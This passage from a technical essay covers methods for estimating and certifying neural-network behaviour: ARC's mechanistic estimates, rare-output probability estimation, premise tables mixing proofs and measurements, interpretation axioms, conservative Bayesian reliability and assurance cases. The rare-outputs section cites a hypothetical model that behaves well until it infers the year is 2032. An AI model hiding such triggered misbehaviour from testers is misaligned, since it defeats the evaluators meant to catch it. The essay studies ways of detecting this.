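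There, ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if no number has been positive). If M is the old maximum and x is the new number, one neuron stores M and the other computes ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, if at all. Their sum is the new maximum, by the same identity that makes g approximate max(x1, x2). Three other neurons use these two. Two of the three each compute a maximum that leaves out one of the earlier numbers, minus the latest number. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest number.

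ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the handmade network. ARC has also not worked out how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up, so it cannot yet calculate the trained network's accuracy from its account of these five neurons. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models.

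Readers have since made some progress on the 432-parameter network. One found a linear formula that closely fits the outputs of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden values move along a spiral, with the angle indicating a position in the sequence, and that the set of active ReLUs follows a fairly stable pattern after a large input. When that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, but each of the 90 possible placements of the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own matrix. Both readers relied heavily on observed activations, but a mechanistic estimate would require deducing the same regularities from the weights.

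### Rare outputs of small transformers

A language model might behave badly so rarely that testing never reveals it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on this problem with transformers of one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The experiments used a harmless rare event, in which the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular token, such as "tree". The researchers chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers used a billion runs to determine the true probabilities.

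The best structural method still began with random samples. It took each sample's vector of activations just before the output scores, split it into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and sorting keeps the computation roughly proportional to n. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, so that any combination could occur.

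This method did better than naive sampling but worse than two kinds of importance sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more likely, then weights each input to correct for this. An input that was 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as under the original distribution counts 1/1,000 as much.

ARC still doubts that such methods will suffice in the worst case, because they have to find inputs that produce the event. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing documents from 2032, but a structural method might find that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the model behaves badly when all three are active. It could then estimate the probability of bad behaviour without anyone finding an input that activates all three. Nobody has demonstrated this on a trained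 language model, and the structural method in these experiments used only the activations at the end of the network. After the experiments, Hilton's team went back to simpler networks.

### Objections and ARC's replies

Training adjusts the weights together, so they may not be independent where a network has learned something. Wu and colleagues may have seen this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their methods have good guarantees only for random networks. They propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

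Michael Winer, in a personal account of ARC's research, concedes that an estimate based on false assumptions could be terrible. He replies that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a better one exists that would explain the failure, and someone could supply it to the estimator. This claim is hard to refute, because a failed search for the better argument may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and writes that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag".

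Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond its input-output behavior. Studying the weights of a network scrambled this way would then reveal no more than running it. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. It conjectures that building the explanation would take about as much computation as training the network.

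The estimate may also depend on an explanation that has to be taken on trust. For example, a training program could try many random networks and keep one with an unusually high average output. The explanation could include this fact, but there may be no short way to check it. ARC accepts unverifiable explanations because it only requires estimates to be accurate on average over training runs. This makes such an estimate much weaker than a certificate, which does not have to be taken on trust.

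Real inputs are another difficulty, since they don't follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. Winer would use samples to learn what the inputs are like, and then calculate the model's behaviour on them from its weights. He considers this safe because nothing has shaped the data to mislead the model's evaluators, though training may have shaped the model to do so. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

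ARC describes the step from random to trained networks as a bet. It hopes to find good methods for random networks and then adapt them to each step of training. An early test case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC doesn't expect its method for random networks to work there, because the method leaves out high-order cumulants, and trained weights can make those the largest. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on a replacement, but no complete solution.

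## Combining proofs and measurements in one claim

Researchers usually have to measure which inputs a subgraph receives in use and what the rest of the network adds to its output, because a proof about the subgraph does not show either. We can state the strength of the combined claim correctly by listing its premises and marking each as proven, measured or assumed.

### Premises and quantifiers

Suppose that a network should output the larger of two numbers. Its early layers read a prompt and compute x1 and x2, and its output is g(x1, x2) + r, where

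g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2)

and r is the total contribution of all other components. The claim that the output is close to max(x1, x2) rests on at least five premises:

| Premise | Support | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| g is within 0.03 of the maximum on the unit square | Proven | Every point of the square |
| x1 and x2 lie in the unit square | Measured, with no exceptions in 3,000 prompts | At least 99.9% of prompts, with 95% confidence |
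| r is between −0.05 and 0.05 | Measured, with no exceptions in 3,000 prompts | At least 99.9% of prompts, with 95% confidence |
| The test prompts are independent draws from the prompts that users will send | Assumed | Unknown |
| The deployed network computes g accurately enough | Assumed | Unknown |

We can rely on the conclusion only for prompts on which every premise holds. If one premise holds for all prompts and another for 99.9% of them, the conclusion holds for 99.9%. If someone had checked r on only 50 hand-picked prompts, the conclusion would cover only those 50, even if we had proved every other premise. If we assume a premise, the conclusion is conditional on it.

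Percentages can be combined only if they refer to the same distribution. A test of r on news articles and a test of x1 and x2 on computer code don't support a joint claim about either kind of text. Averages need particular care because if the size of r averages 0.05, it could still be 0.5 on as many as one prompt in ten.

### What a proof takes for granted

The proof about g has its own conditions, which short statements of the result tend to omit. One is the input region, so the table needs a separate premise about x1 and x2.

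The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, with no rounding. In single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, rounding changes g by less than one in a million. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three digits. In that format the three weights become about 0.98828, 1.02344 and 0.98047, and g(1, 1) is 1.03125. The error is 0.03125, so the certified limit of 0.03 does not hold for the function that runs. To fix this, we could prove a bound for the rounded weights and add an allowance for rounding in the intermediate steps.

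A proof also does not show that its specification is right. The proof about g would be valid even if x1 and x2 were not the numbers in the prompt. For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish correctness from what they call perfection in safety-critical software. Software is correct if it meets its written requirements, which may be wrong, and perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it runs. A proof of correctness is evidence that the software is perfect, but does not establish it.

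Finally, the verifier or proof checker may contain a bug, but this hardly matters for g because anyone can check the five corner values by hand.

### The joint claim, step by step

We found no exceptions in 3,000 prompts in either measurement, so by the 3/n rule we have 95% confidence, for each kind of exception separately, that it affects at most 0.1% of prompts. We then get the joint claim from three sums.

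One sum bounds the error. When x1 and x2 lie in the square, g is within 0.03 of the maximum. When r is also small, it moves the output by at most another 0.05, so the total error is at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08.

If at most 0.1% of prompts send g outside the square and at most 0.1% produce a large r, then at most 0.2% do either. The error is at most 0.08 on the remaining prompts, which make up at least 99.8% of the total.

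The 3/n rule gives a wrong limit in at most 5% of tests, so the chance that at least one of our two limits is wrong is at most 10%. We can therefore make the joint claim, with at least 90% confidence, that the network's output is within 0.08 of max(x1, x2) on at least 99.8% of prompts.

These sums hold even if the two measurements are not independent, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The exceptions would range from 0.1% of prompts, if both problems always affected the same prompts, to 0.2%, if they never did. Assuming independence would barely improve the results, raising 0.998 to 0.999², or 0.998001, and 0.90 to 0.95², or 0.9025. The prompts within each test must still be independent draws, because the 3/n rule depends on that.

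If both tests used the same 3,000 prompts, we can count a prompt as an exception if it has either problem. This gives a single test with no exceptions, and the claim improves to 99.9% of prompts with 95% confidence. We still need the sums when the tests used different prompts, for example because different research groups ran them.

We could skip the proof and compare the network's output with the maximum directly. If the error stayed below 0.08 on 3,000 random prompts, this would also support a claim about 99.9% of prompts with 95% confidence. The proof becomes useful when the network has to handle new kinds of prompts or developers retrain other parts of it, because the result about g still holds and only the measured premises need new tests. Developers could also use the proof to decide what to monitor. For example, they could add a check that raises an alarm whenever x1 or x2 leaves the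 range from 0 to 1. The second premise would then hold on every prompt that raised no alarm, without any sampling.

The joint claim sets no limit on the error for the remaining prompts, which could make up 0.2% of the total. A claim about the average error needs such a limit. If we could prove that the error never exceeds 10, the average error would be at most 0.08 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.10.

### Checking an interpretation part by part

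Most interpretations describe several steps of a computation, and each step can be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a program that should match the network step by step. They divide the network into components and the program into the same number of steps. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. They propose four axioms that must each hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution.

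| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's activations after step i, translated into symbols, and the program's result after its first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The same activations, and the result when the program performs only step i, starting from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output before and after the program takes over the first i steps |
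| Component replaceability | The network's output before and after the program takes over only step i |

They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The model was 99.76% accurate.

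Their interpretation has three steps. The first layer reads the text and stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether particular choices satisfy the formula. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. For each step, the table gives ε, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of formulas that violate the axiom.

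| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Trying the choices | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Combining the results | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 0.004% figure also comes from the 3/n rule, since there were no mismatches in 80,000 test formulas. Here "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" count as the same clause. If the order has to match too, ε rises to 85%.

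The weakest part is the description of the neurons, which gets at least one of the 34 wrong on up to 18.2% of formulas. These errors rarely change the answer, presumably because several neurons respond to the same formula. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron has a list of choices and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. This version predicted which neurons were active less accurately, with an ε of 30.9%, but preserved the answer better, with an ε of 0.3%, so a test of outputs alone would have favoured it.

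The replaceability figures also depend on how symbols are converted back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active above 0.5, but convert "active" back to 2. Without this exaggeration, up to 24.9% of answers change.

Palumbo and colleagues checked all four axioms only statistically, by counting violations on test formulas. They did not check two further axioms, which they consider hard to establish. These would require that a compiler could turn the program back into a network with the same weights as the original, or at least the same architecture. But part of their supporting analysis covers every formula. They used the weights to calculate a lower limit on attention, which shows that the second variable in every clause except the first gives most of its attention to its own clause. They also showed that the final token divides its attention almost evenly, giving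 each of the 41 tokens between 2.1% and 2.9%. Their account of the first layer therefore combines limits that hold for every formula with a measured rate of agreement.

#### How the errors of separate steps combine

Adding up the steps' errors works here as it did for g. According to the component equivalence figures, at most 0.004% + 18.2% + 0.4%, or 18.6%, of formulas go wrong at some step, so the program's final answer can differ from the network's on no more than that share. When Palumbo and colleagues measured the difference directly, they got an upper bound of 1.3%. The summed bound is valid but much looser, because most errors about individual neurons disappear when the last step combines them.

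Summing the steps' failure rates gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but the limit soon becomes useless as steps are added. If each of 100 steps fails on 1% of inputs, the limit is 100%. Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a limit for the replaceability axioms only under strong additional assumptions, such as that every component of the network is invertible, so they test whole prefixes as well as single steps.

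To show the difference, they replaced 1% of the clauses from the program's first step with random ones. The component figures for the later steps stayed the same, because those tests start from the network's own activations. Prefix equivalence for the final answer got worse, with ε rising from 1.3% to about 3%, because it takes earlier errors into account.

### Doubt about the proof itself

So far we have treated the proven premise as certain, but software engineers have long disagreed about whether to rely on such premises. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extremes. "Statistical" engineers accept only claims supported by realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionist" engineers look for evidence that the software has no faults. Later work combines the two approaches by assigning a probability to the software having no faults.

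Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. One might claim that its design has no faults, but a regulator would probably accept only that this is highly probable.

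Suppose the primary system fails on a random demand with probability pA, and the secondary system is imperfect with probability pB. Littlewood and Rushby prove that both fail together with probability at most pA × pB. These probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a fixed property of the secondary system and doesn't vary between demands. Once we know pA and pB, learning that the secondary system is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the primary fails on a random demand. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be a mistake, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

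People rarely know pA and pB exactly, and one mistake, such as misunderstanding a safety requirement, could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for shared faults. With C = 1/100,000, pA = 1/1,000 and pB = 1/100, the limit is 1/100,000 + 1/100,000, or 2 in 100,000.

#### Adding failure-free tests

We can treat a certificate in the same way. Let θ be the probability that the certificate and its assumptions are correct, in which case the component never fails in use. With probability 1 − θ, something is wrong and the component fails at an unknown rate q. We then run n independent tests, and the component passes them all.

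A perfect component always passes, while an imperfect one passes with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after the tests is

(1 − θ)·q·(1 − q)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q)^n).

We don't know q, but we can look for the value that makes this fraction largest. With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, three possible values give:

| Failure rate q if imperfect | Chance of passing 1,000 tests if imperfect | Expected failure rate after passing |
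|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.005 in 100,000 |

A high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and a very low one does little harm. The worst value lies in between, near 1/n. To find a limit for every q, note that the denominator is at least θ. In the numerator, q·(1 − q)^n is largest at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is just below 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

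(1 − θ)/(θ·e·n) = 0.1/(0.9 × 2.718 × 1,000) ≈ 4.1 in 100,000.

Maximizing the whole fraction gives a slightly lower limit of 3.9 in 100,000.

If q instead has a range of possible values, each with its own probability, the result can't get worse. The distribution averages the numerators and the denominators across those values, so the new fraction lies between the smallest and largest of the original fractions, as in the cubic proof for the Max-of-K transformer.

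*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves a more general version, which gives the worst-case probability of surviving any number of future demands. Methods of this kind, called conservative Bayesian inference, don't require a full prior distribution for the failure rate, which experts would find very hard to provide. However, the worst value of q depends on the question. A single passed test would almost prove perfection if we assumed q was close to 1, even though that assumption sounds pessimistic. We therefore can't use the worst case for the next demand to calculate the probability that the component is perfect.

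θ is especially informative for long periods of use, because the probability of never failing is at least θ. Testing adds confidence about the near future. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, a safety system in a fleet of cars has run for a year without failing. In the worst case, the chance of another year without failure is above 80% if θ was 0.5 at the start, and above 95% if θ was 0.9.

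#### Where θ could come from

Any particular value of θ is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. Earlier products from the same process could serve as evidence, but nobody can know for certain that those were perfect either, and the new product might differ from them in some important way.

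Strigini and Povyakalo reply to the second difficulty that even past products need not be known for certain to be perfect. If a product has passed strict checks and run for a long time without failing, its failure rate is probably zero or very close to zero. For a worst-case prediction, one can replace that range with a single small failure rate, and the calculation still works. Their reply does not settle whether the past products are relevant to the new one, which is a problem for all statistical prediction.

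In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed finding plausible values by experiment. One could ask aircraft certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or count how many such systems have run without a failure. They also note that nobody needs to justify the whole lifetime of an aircraft type at once. About 1,000 test flights can't support a prediction for 100 million flights, but they may be enough to support one for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

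The worst-case expected failure rate also depends on θ. With 1,000 passed tests, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it from about 4 to about 28 in 100,000. Results from verification competitions could provide a rough error rate for the tools that produce neural network certificates, but they would not measure how often people specify the wrong property or region.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the approach to tests that may depend on each other. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in the future, using collections of possible priors.

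### Assurance cases

Engineers of critical systems often write their reasoning down as an assurance case, also called a safety case. In Littlewood and Rushby's description, they start from the losses to avoid and a tolerable rate for each, then argue from evidence about the system and its development that the system meets those targets. A supported claim about a subsystem can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system. The table of premises for g could be the case for one such claim.

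Littlewood and Rushby cite a result of Littlewood and Povyakalo that combining claims about two systems requires us to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is, we can be 85% confident that the two systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% without any assumption of independence, as they did for our two measurements. Some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains, so UK assessors commonly reject claimed failure probabilities below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

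A case can contain sound evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion. A common error is to treat a proof about one part as a proof about the whole. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. That computer gave the right commands but had a fault that kept it from sending them. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistake in the requirements for judging which computer was healthy, so a proof that each program met its requirements would not have prevented it. They recommend monitoring the properties that appear in the safety case, such as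 the distribution of fuel between tanks, rather than each component's own requirements.

For a neural network, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude from the proof about g that the network outputs the larger number, without measuring r.

Another error is to count the same evidence twice. If we also tested a paraphrase of each of the 3,000 prompts, and each paraphrase nearly always gave the same result as its original, the extra tests would not halve the limit of 0.1%. Similarly, if we are 90% sure of a certificate partly because the component has passed 1,000 tests, those tests already affect θ, so we can't count them again in n.

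### Proposals for grading interpretability evidence

Interpretability has no agreed equivalent of an assurance case, but several proposals move toward one. An early proposal, *What's your Use Case?*, divides a mechanistic interpretation into claims that each need their own kind of evaluation. In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by virtues drawn from four schools in the philosophy of science.

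Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined 10 papers that use causal terms such as "circuit" and "mediator", and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its experiments would support a causal conclusion. They want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. This would amount to publishing the "assumed" rows of a premise table.

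The most detailed proposal is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026. It asks five questions about a circuit claim:

- Does the claim define clearly what the circuit is supposed to do?
- Do the experiments show that the circuit causes the behaviour?
- Does the result extend beyond the tested conditions?
- Are the measurements reliable?
- Does the evidence support the description of the mechanism?

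The answers lead to a verdict on a five-tier scale inspired partly by how medicine grades evidence. The highest tier requires a pass on all five questions, an account of every component, a new quantitative prediction that experiments have confirmed, and a test of where the claim stops holding.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers concluded that it performs variable binding, meaning that it tracks which name belongs to which argument. Ablating the circuit makes the predictions worse, which is good evidence that the circuit matters. But a simpler mechanism, which copies the nth name in the function's definition to the nth place in the documentation, would give the same answers on all the tested prompts. Nobody had tried prompts on which the two mechanisms predict different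 names, or checked whether the ablation also harms other code-completion tasks. The verdict is "causally suggestive" because the evidence that the circuit performs variable binding is weaker than the evidence that it matters.

The framework's overview lists ablation, patching, causal scrubbing and weight analysis among its methods, but not formal verification. A proof could still extend a result beyond the tested prompts by showing that the circuit matches the full network on every prompt built from a large set of templates. It would not help to choose between two mechanisms that give the same answers on all those prompts.
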